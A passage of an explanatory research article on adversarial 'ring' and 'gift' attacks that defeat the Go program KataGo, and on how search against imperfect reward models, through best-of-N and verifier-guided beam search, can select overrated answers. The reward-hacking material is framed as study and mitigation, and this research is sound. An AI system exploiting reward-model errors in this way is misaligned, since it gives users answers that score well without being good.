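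The researchers also compared the numbers inside the network for these positions. Each layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. When the ring was broken, two or three channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original network and a later one whose training included ring positions. When the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, those channels did not stand out from the others.

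This evidence shows that the network responds strongly to whether a ring is complete, but it does not show that the network counts liberties twice. Wang and colleagues say the error may begin before layer 26, because differences between the two networks were already clear around layer 21.

KataGo also misjudges groups that are not rings. Partway through its training, the cyclic adversary was already beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did so by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. This method almost never worked when KataGo had 4,096 visits. The adversary later came to rely on rings, and eventually on traps that take more moves to complete, which are harder for a search to detect.

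### A program without convolutions

If passing information between neighbours causes the error, a network that works differently might avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with a vision transformer, in which every layer can combine information from any two parts of the board. They trained it only on games against itself. According to their page *Vision transformer*, the program beat one professional and split two games with another, who agreed to avoid a complicated corner opening in the second game. The researchers estimate it is about as strong as the best human players when it uses 32,768 visits per move.

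The transformer misjudged rings too. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. A version trained further against the transformer won 78%, even though the transformer had 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring. The program even misjudged rings on 11 × 11 boards, where information has less distance to travel.

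The winning games differ in detail. In one, the adversary completed its central group by move 49, but the transformer did not close the ring around it until move 248. The transformer captured the inner group soon afterwards. The adversary then built another group inside the same space and captured the ring at move 335. However, Wu wrote in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about this research, that the attack still targets a cyclic group.

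Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, and suggest that self-play training or deep learning in general may be. Their result shows that removing convolutions is not enough to remove the weakness. But a transformer could also learn to count liberties by passing totals between neighbours, and the two kinds of network could fail for different reasons. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

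The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in training, is consistent with the test result, because the transformer also learned from self-play, where rings were presumably just as rare. Thin training data, one of the six sources of error listed at the start, is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation. The exact calculation that goes wrong inside the network is still unknown.

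### Attacks on other programs and on single positions

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues (2022) had already trained an opponent to find the best response to a Go program, in order to estimate the program's worst-case performance. Like the adversary that beat KataGo, this opponent used the target's policy in its own search. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero when the replica did not search, and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues could not test the replica, and their estimates of its strength range from about 300th in the world to slightly better than any human.

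Go is too large for anyone to compute a program's exact worst case, so the win rates show only a minimum level of weakness. A better-trained opponent might beat the replica more often.

Lan and colleagues altered positions from recorded games rather than training an opponent. They added one or two stones that made almost no difference to either side's chances, as judged by KataGo with 800 visits, then looked for cases in which a program with less search made a serious mistake. In one example, KataGo with 50 visits would normally kill a large white group. After the researchers added two pointless stones elsewhere, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live.

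The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which the researchers found at least one such position. A losing move lowers the chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points, and a wrong estimate is off by at least that much.

| KataGo's visits | Losing move, one stone added | Losing move, up to two added | Wrong estimate, one stone added | Wrong estimate, up to two added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
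| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 53% | 58% |

With one stone added, KataGo played losing moves in more games at five visits than at one, so a very short search may have made it easier to mislead. But the difference is only three games, and by 50 visits the attack's success rate had fallen sharply. The percentages also don't measure how often KataGo makes such mistakes, because each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average and counted as a failure if KataGo failed in just one of them.

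Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly recognised the added stones as pointless in 90% of cases, and agreed about the rest after discussion. They could confirm every losing move the program made without searching, but only 70% of those it made after searching, because these mistakes were subtler.

Part of the error comes from the record of recent moves, which KataGo's network receives along with the board. Lan and colleagues found that the network often relied too heavily on the last move. In the example with the white group, the network found the right move even without search if the last move in the record was a nearby white one.

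Wang and colleagues criticise these positions as unrealistic because the added moves include one by KataGo, so in the game record KataGo has just played a pointless stone or passed. An attacker who could force KataGo to make a chosen move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a game into the positions they found.

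## Can more search or more training remove a Go program's blind spot?

Longer searches and training on positions that contain rings both make KataGo harder to beat with a ring. Neither had removed the weakness by May 2024, the date of the newest KataGo network in the published attacks described here.

### Win rates against longer searches

Wang and colleagues played their cyclic adversary, which wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones, against one KataGo network and varied how much KataGo searched. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

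| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows differ by only five games, which could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be due to chance.

The win rate may not measure how well KataGo judges rings, and Wang and colleagues give three reasons:

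- The adversary's search assumes that KataGo does not search, so the adversary may play worse against long searches even if KataGo is just as easy to fool.
- With more search, KataGo plays less like the opponents the adversary trained against.
- KataGo may form fewer rings when it searches more, and so avoid the danger without recognising it.

Good evidence supports the first effect. An older version of the adversary won all its test games when it simulated KataGo's full search, but not when it left the search out. The newer adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with one million visits. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, found that in five of those losses the adversary had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The adversary found the right move in all five once it simulated KataGo with some search, though the amount it needed ranged from 10 visits to 100,000. If it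 had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

### The last chance to win

Pelrine also tested KataGo's judgement without the adversary. He took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and let it search longer there. Some moves only postponed the decision, for example by making a threat that the opponent had to answer. The table lists these as inconclusive.

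| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Search corrects many of these mistakes. But Pelrine chose positions that KataGo had got wrong at 1,600 visits, so the results could hardly get worse with more visits. The test therefore can't measure how often a longer search replaces a winning move with a losing one.

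These games also came from an older adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final adversary trained against up to 131,072 visits, and its traps are harder to see. The researchers took five games that it won against KataGo with one million visits, and gave KataGo one billion visits in the last position it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. One billion visits is about 100 times what programs typically use in computer tournaments.

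### Why search helps so slowly

Almost every position in KataGo's search still contains the ring, so almost every score contains the same error, and averaging the scores cannot remove it. The search gets better information only from lines that reach the capture or come close to it.

The policy network sends few visits down those lines. When several moves look equally good, the PUCT formula gives each a share of the visits close to its probability from the policy network. Suppose the capture takes three moves by the attacker, with a reply by KataGo after each of the first two. If the policy gives each attacking move 5% and each reply 50%, about one visit in 32,000 follows the whole line. If the attacker needs a fourth move, with one more reply before it, the figure is one in 1.28 million. (These probabilities are invented.)

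Once some visits reach the capture, the search starts to choose the attacking moves more often, and its estimate can change quickly. This would help explain why KataGo's estimated chance of winning often drops sharply just before KataGo loses the ring.

Even short traps can take a lot of search to avoid. In six positions from games against the older adversary, the capture came three moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. KataGo solved none of them with 5,000 visits, two with 50,000 and five with 500,000. It got the sixth wrong with one million visits but solved it with 2.5 million.

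Training against deeper search also seems to have taught the adversary to set longer traps. Pelrine compared 25 of the older adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 of the final adversary's wins at ten million. The capture came an average of 6.36 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it in the first group, and 8.36 moves after in the second. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. Some of it may come from looking only at games the adversary won, since a long search defeats the shorter traps. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small, because the final adversary won about three-quarters of its games even at ten million visits.

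In these results, longer search partly corrected KataGo's errors and did not amplify them. KataGo lost fewer games when it searched longer, and it eventually found a winning move in most of the positions from the older adversary's games.

However, extra search improves KataGo's ordinary play much more than its resistance to adversaries. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much search KataGo needed to beat a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. KataGo needed more search than that to beat their strongest adversaries, even though these adversaries play poorly by human standards.

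### A rule against passing

Wang and colleagues stopped the passing attack with a hand-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only if every legal move lies inside territory it would keep even if it passed on every turn. The rule also bars KataGo from playing inside that territory, where it might fill in its own liberties and lose the stones.

After the search finishes, the rule sets the probability of a forbidden pass to zero. KataGo's network still misjudges the score, but the program can no longer pass because of that error. The rule does not help against rings, and the cyclic adversary won 95.7% of its games against KataGo with the rule and 4,096 visits.

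The rule makes KataGo slightly weaker, by roughly 30 Elo points. KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

The rule also creates a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever side plays there first loses its stones, so the right move is often to pass. In one position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the rule, KataGo has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another adversary, which they trained starting from an early KataGo network, repeatedly set up such positions.

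Wu, who wrote KataGo, had dealt with other known weaknesses by hand. He coded the inputs for ladders and liberties, and added many variations of one complicated opening to the network's training. He also used training to address the weakness with rings.

### Training on ring positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions containing rings. He included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties so the network could learn when a ring was in danger. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples.

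This worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo won all 400 test games when it searched, and without search it lost 5.9% of 2,000. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000. It still captured rings, though in the sample game the ring was at the middle of one side instead of in a corner. The extra training also made the adversary more specialised. Its win rate against the original KataGo network with 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 56%.

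Tseng and colleagues repeated the test with later networks. The last column shows the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computation used to train KataGo.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | original, rings | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | retrained, rings | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
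| December 2023 | new, gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | retrained, rings | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | retrained, rings | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | retrained, larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | retrained, larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(Wang and colleagues put the original adversary's share at 14%, because they used a lower estimate of the cost of training KataGo.)

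In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network. By May, the ring adversary's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

The researchers then trained the 2023 ring adversary further against the May 2024 network. It learned to build larger, oblong rings and won most of its games. The extra training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo. The adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped.

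In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu offers an explanation for why training on some rings does not protect KataGo against others. Fights around rings differ in the size of the ring, the eyes inside it, the liberties of each group and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them and few rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not seem to carry over to rings. An adversary needs to find only one kind of ring that KataGo misjudges, and has little reason to look for more.

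### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand is slow, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started with the KataGo network from June 2022 and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

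Over the nine rounds, KataGo's training used 282 GPU-days and the adversary's used 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a known attack took little compute. At 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each round's adversary, and it still beat the earlier ones, but its win rate seldom reached 100%.

The researchers tested the final version of KataGo against the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against. They trained two more adversaries from networks that predated the nine rounds.

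| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New, from an early network | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New, from an early network | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| New, from the original adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| New, from the original adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

All three attacks used rings. The training gave some protection, because neither of the new adversaries won often against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Before the training, the original adversary had quickly learned to beat KataGo at high visit counts. But the ninth adversary shows that KataGo was still vulnerable even with a long search.

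The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly when KataGo used 16 or more visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that these adversaries had got stuck on weak strategies, because the ninth adversary beat every earlier version of KataGo.

The adversaries varied the group inside the ring, which was very large in the second round, small in the middle rounds, and a small diamond in the ninth. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can usually escape by capturing the inner group before losing the ring. Tseng and colleagues say even an amateur would get this right practically every time. KataGo, however, had to learn many of the variations separately.

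The defence also made KataGo weaker. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the version that had been through all nine rounds, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work, but finding the attacks would have to take much less computation. Changing the network's architecture has not solved the problem either, since their transformer also misjudged rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers lost to the cyclic adversary less often, but Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable to some ring positions.

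### The gift attack

The gift adversary exploits a different error. Most versions of Go have a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. In one common shape, a player can give the opponent two stones and then capture one back, which is usually harmless. The adversary arranges the earlier moves so that capturing back would repeat a position and is illegal. KataGo gives away the two stones anyway, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

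Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. He thinks the network has overgeneralized from ordinary games, where the shape appears fairly often but the rule almost never matters. The training data therefore contain many similar shapes, but very few in which the usual judgement is wrong.

According to Wu, the mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, and both the policy network and the value estimate miss it. Search fixes it more easily than it fixes rings because the mistake is so close. As with rings, the search has to visit moves that the policy rates as unlikely before it can find the problem, but it needs far fewer of these visits. The attack weakened much faster than the ring attacks as KataGo searched longer, though the adversary still won 91% of its games against 512 visits, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman.

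### Steering self-play towards errors

If self-play rarely reaches the positions a network misjudges, one remedy is to change how the program chooses moves in those games. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a version of MCTS that does this by assuming the opponent searches only briefly.

On the program's own turns in the tree, it uses PUCT as usual. On the opponent's turns, it uses PUCT only for a fixed number of visits, N_scl. After that it freezes the visit counts and picks each reply a with probability

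N_scl(s,a) / N_scl

where N_scl(s,a) is the number of visits that reply had received when the counts froze. Suppose N_scl is 5, and the first five visits went four times to a bad reply and once to a good one. Every later visit has an 80% chance of following the bad reply, even if the search has since discovered that it loses. The move that sets this trap therefore keeps a high score. The adversary that beat KataGo searched in a similar way, but took its predictions straight from KataGo's policy network.

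Joshi first tested the method in chess games where the program starts without its queen. The table shows the program's win percentage against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched | Ordinary MCTS | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

More search eventually made ordinary MCTS worse here. Joshi attributes this to the fact that a long search assumes a strong opponent, while a program without its queen has to rely on its opponent's mistakes. The problem comes from a wrong model of the opponent, so the result is not evidence that search amplified the evaluation's errors.

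In self-play, the method leads the program into positions that its network misjudges. In one example, ordinary search chose a rook move that kept the game level. With N_scl at 5, the program pushed a pawn instead. Its network scored the resulting position at 0.004, almost exactly even, but a long search scored it at −0.82, close to lost. Ordinary self-play would have avoided the position, so the network could not have learned from it.

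Training programs usually get variety by choosing some moves at random, which weakens their play. Joshi compared this method with search-contempt at settings that gave equally varied results in self-play. With 1,000 visits per move, search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, a lead of 70 Elo points, though 100 games is a small sample. Joshi did not train a new network on the resulting games, and so did not test the claim that such training would make programs harder to attack.

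Search-contempt may also work better on some errors than others, because it looks for positions where a short search and a longer one disagree. Mistakes that a few hundred more visits can expose would be easier to find. In Pelrine's ten ring positions, however, KataGo was still wrong after 1,600 visits, so a program that trained with 1,000 visits would often find no disagreement.

### KataGo in 2026

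According to KataGo's training site, volunteers were still contributing games in June 2025. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their results do not show whether current networks still misjudge rings.

KataGo lost a match to a person in July 2026, but under very different conditions. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. In the deciding game, KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. The handicap gave him an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start. The report does not mention a ring, and says he avoided complicated fights, built up territory and won by 11.5 points.

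Testing the current networks would require an adversary trained specifically against them. The May 2024 network beat the earlier adversaries almost every time at the settings tested, but it lost 56% of its games to an adversary trained against it, even when it searched with 65,536 visits.

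## What happens when search optimises a learned reward model?

When KataGo misjudges a ring, the capture eventually happens and the rules of Go determine the result. A program that searches for the best answer to an open-ended question usually has no such correction. A language model, a neural network that generates text a small piece at a time, proposes answers. A reward model scores them, and the search keeps the highest-scoring ones. If the reward model overrates a bad answer, the program may return it.

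### Two ways to search over text

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest case of the optimizer's curse. The language model writes N complete answers to the same question, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

Beam search scores unfinished answers as well. The language model writes K possible first steps, and the program keeps the b highest-scoring ones, where b is the beam width. The model then writes K/b continuations of each one kept, and the program again keeps the b highest-scoring. This repeats until the remaining solutions are complete. The scores can come from a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct, or from an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. Researchers call both kinds of model verifiers.

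Suppose the question is how many pens Mia has left if she buys three packs of 12 and gives away seven. The answer is 29. The language model writes four first steps, and the verifier scores them. (The steps and scores are invented.)

| First step | Can it still lead to 29? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 − 7 = 5 pens left in each pack | no | 0.80 |
| 3 × 7 = 21 pens given away | no | 0.75 |
| 3 × 12 = 36 pens in total | yes | 0.70 |
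| 3 + 12 = 15 pens in total | no | 0.20 |

With a beam width of 2, the program keeps the first two steps and discards the only sound one, so it cannot recover, however good the later scores are. With a beam width of 3, it also keeps the sound step. Best-of-4 sampling would complete all four solutions, so 29 would be among the answers, but the program would return it only if it got the highest score.

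### True reward rises and then falls

Cobbe and colleagues (2021) showed that a verifier can stop helping when it has too many candidate solutions to choose from. Measuring this effect precisely would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true reward and used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured how the true reward changed.

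It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-N sampling, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

The expression under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the language model normally writes. It is 0 for one candidate, 1.4 for ten and 5.9 for 1,000. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.0 with about 147 candidates, falls to 0.66 with 60,000, and loses the whole gain at about 24 million.

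Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, because the choices keep improving when values and errors are normally distributed, as in the earlier example. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that selection favours answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

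The experiment used the output of a larger neural network as the true reward. The results therefore show how a small reward model's scores differ from the larger model's, but they don't measure any difference between the larger model's scores and what people want.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows why a reward model with a low average error can still be badly wrong about the answers that search selects. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. With N candidates, each answer has only N chances to appear, so selection can make it at most N times as likely as it would be in a single draw. The mean squared error on the chosen answer is therefore at most Nε², and the average error is at most √N·ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 allows an average error of up to 0.5 on answers chosen from 100 candidates.

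Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-N falls short of a good alternative policy by at most

C/N + √N·ε

where C is large if the language model rarely writes the kind of answer that the alternative would give. The first term falls as N grows, because good answers are more likely to turn up. The second rises, because badly overrated answers also turn up. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues constructed examples in which the loss really does grow with √N.

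### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

Beam search applies the same imperfect scores at every step. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared it with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes several complete solutions and discards none. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). The verifier was either an outcome value model or a process reward model.

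Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. With a single finished solution, guided search had much higher coverage than repeated sampling, and on GSM8K the process reward model gave it a lead of more than 20 percentage points. That search had fallen behind repeated sampling by 16 solutions, and was about five points lower at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

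The next table compares guided search with repeated sampling on MATH, using DeepSeekMath. The differences are in percentage points. In the rows marked "new", the training data left out that difficulty level.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
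| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, new | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, new | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search did worst on hard problems, where it should have been most useful. Noisy or missing labels in the process reward model's training data may partly explain its results.

The comparison gives guided search an advantage. To finish 32 solutions, guided search generates 256 candidates at each step, about eight times as much text as repeated sampling needs.

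To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined the problems that search with the outcome value model failed to solve. They completed each partial solution several times and counted it as sound if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the language model wrote sound partial solutions, but the search discarded all of them at some step. In the other failures, the language model wrote no sound partial solution at some step. The search was most likely to discard every sound partial solution when few candidates were sound.

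Yu, Li and Wang also looked at the first step alone, increasing the number of candidates to as many as 256. With more candidates, more problems had at least one sound first step, but the verifiers kept a sound one only slightly more often, and in some settings less often.

As the number of finished solutions grew, the coverage of guided search rose more slowly than that of repeated sampling, but it still rose, so this result does not show amplification. A separate test came closer to showing it. When the researchers kept the beam width at eight and generated more candidates per step, coverage on MATH stopped improving and sometimes fell.

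Coverage also overstates the benefit of repeated sampling if the user needs one answer. A set of 32 solutions that includes a correct one is fully useful only if something, such as an exact checker for a formal proof, can identify it. Otherwise an imperfect reward model may have to choose, which brings back the problem of best-of-N.

### Why a weak generator makes scoring errors worse

Joo and Klabjan (August 2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain mathematically how search loses sound beginnings. They start with a beam width of 1, so the search keeps only the highest-scoring beginning at each step. The score is the true value plus a fixed bias and a random error, and the random errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

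Suppose the candidates include S sound beginnings and U unsound ones. Let Γ be the largest lead that any sound beginning has over any unsound one, before the random errors. For every number λ,

P(the search keeps an unsound beginning) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^S · [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^U]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The formula gives a minimum probability of failure because the proof covers only one of the ways the search can fail. The formula's first factor is the probability that every sound beginning has a random error below λ. The second is the probability that at least one unsound beginning has an error above Γ + λ, which is enough to overcome the largest possible lead. If both happen, an unsound beginning gets the highest score.

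A weak generator (a language model that seldom writes sound steps) affects both factors. It produces fewer sound beginnings, so it is more likely that all of them have unremarkable errors, and more unsound ones, so it is more likely that at least one has a very favourable error. The table shows the effect when every sound beginning is truly better than every unsound one by exactly σ. The third column uses the λ that gives the highest minimum, and the fourth is the exact probability for this example.

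| Sound | Unsound | Minimum chance of failure from the theorem | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4% | 12% |
| 1 | 15 | 49% | 74% |
| 10 | 150 | 31% | 57% |

The verifier is equally accurate in all three rows. With the weaker generator, its errors cause about six times as many failures in a pool of 16. The last row has a similar proportion of sound beginnings to the second and ten times as many candidates, but failure is less likely. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that generating more candidates always makes search worse. Whether it does depends on how often very large errors occur.

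A wider beam helps because more errors have to coincide. With a beam width of w, the search loses every sound beginning only if at least w unsound beginnings score higher than every sound one. In the second row, keeping four of the 16 candidates instead of one would cut the chance of losing the only sound beginning from 74% to 39%.

The risk also accumulates over a long solution, because a single bad step can cause failure. If the search has at least a 5% chance of discarding every sound partial solution at each of 20 steps, the chance of failure is at least 64%. This holds even under the model's assumption that the verifier's errors don't grow toward the end of the solution.

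### Keeping a more varied beam

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to avoid filling the beam with similar beginnings, since the verifier may overrate all of them for the same reason. The search chooses the set with the highest value of

(sum of the scores) − B·√(sum of the similarities between all pairs)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1, each beginning also counts as a pair with itself, and B reflects how large the shared errors might be. For two identical beginnings the square root is 2, and for two unrelated ones it is about 1.4. The unrelated pair can therefore win with slightly lower scores. If the verifier's errors vary smoothly between similar beginnings and B is large enough, this formula gives the set's lowest possible true value.

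They tested the method with two small language models and a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The number of candidates is the total at each step, of which ordinary beam search keeps a quarter.

| Language model and problems | Candidates | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search | Varied beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
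| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 16 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| | 64 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH-500 | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 16 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| | 64 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Compared with ordinary beam search, the varied beam changed the results by between −0.2 and +4.4 percentage points. It added only about 0.3% to the running time. Joo and Klabjan report average gains of 17% to 35%, but these are relative gains and depend heavily on two sets of 30 competition problems. There, a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% doubles the score but represents little more than one extra problem. (The paper's text and its results table also disagree about some of these scores.)

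In a further test on 100 MATH problems, the researchers added random noise to the verifier's scores. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and the varied beam lost 1.4%.

Ordinary beam search did better with 64 candidates than with 16 in every pair of rows in the table, although the verifier's errors limited the benefit of search at these sizes.

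### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

If the reward model is least reliable on unusual answers, the search can subtract a penalty for being unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. On an answer unlike those, the network reproduces the features badly. Their program therefore ranks answers by

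adjusted score = reward − λ × (squared error of the small network)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The small network was trained only on GSM8K, and the method was tested on three sets of problems, using best-of-N with up to 512 candidates. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Scoring method | GSM8K, best result | GSM8K, 512 candidates | MATH-500, best result | MATH-500, 512 candidates | BIG-Bench Hard, best result | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 candidates |
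|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The first row clearly shows amplification. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks in mathematics and other subjects, searching longer with the same reward model reduced accuracy from 17.3% to 1.7%. The penalty prevented much of this loss. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer worked even better.

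In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, but the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer was long and methodical but didn't present its result in the required format. Some of the gain may therefore come from favouring correctly formatted answers, which is easier than judging the mathematics.

The method adds two neural network passes per answer. They can run in parallel with the ordinary scoring, and together they use about as much compute as that scoring does. The small network also needs training, but only on the language model's own answers, without human ratings.

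Huang and colleagues use a different method, InferenceTimePessimism. Their program weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, then picks an answer at random according to these weights. A second setting controls how cautious the program is, so the number of candidates no longer has to control that too. They prove that, with caution fixed and enough candidates, the result cannot fall below a certain level however many more are added.

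They tested it with the language model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and up to 8,192 candidates. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N made accuracy on GSM8K 5.6% lower than the language model's own, while the cautious method made it 0.9% higher. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. The cautious method had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of reward model and task, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers used the best caution setting for each combination, which a user would have to find by testing.

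In these results, the effect of a large search depends heavily on the reward model. Best-of-N with thousands of candidates made answers worse with the weakest reward model on GSM8K but worked well with the strongest.

### Limiting the amount of selection

The simplest way to limit the search is to stop adding candidates before the true reward begins to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by such a threshold, past which the true reward is lower than at the threshold although the reward model's score keeps rising. Finding the threshold requires measuring the true reward, and the reward model was supposed to replace that measurement.

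It may be possible to estimate the threshold from the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model a reward model that learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in line with

√min(log M, K)

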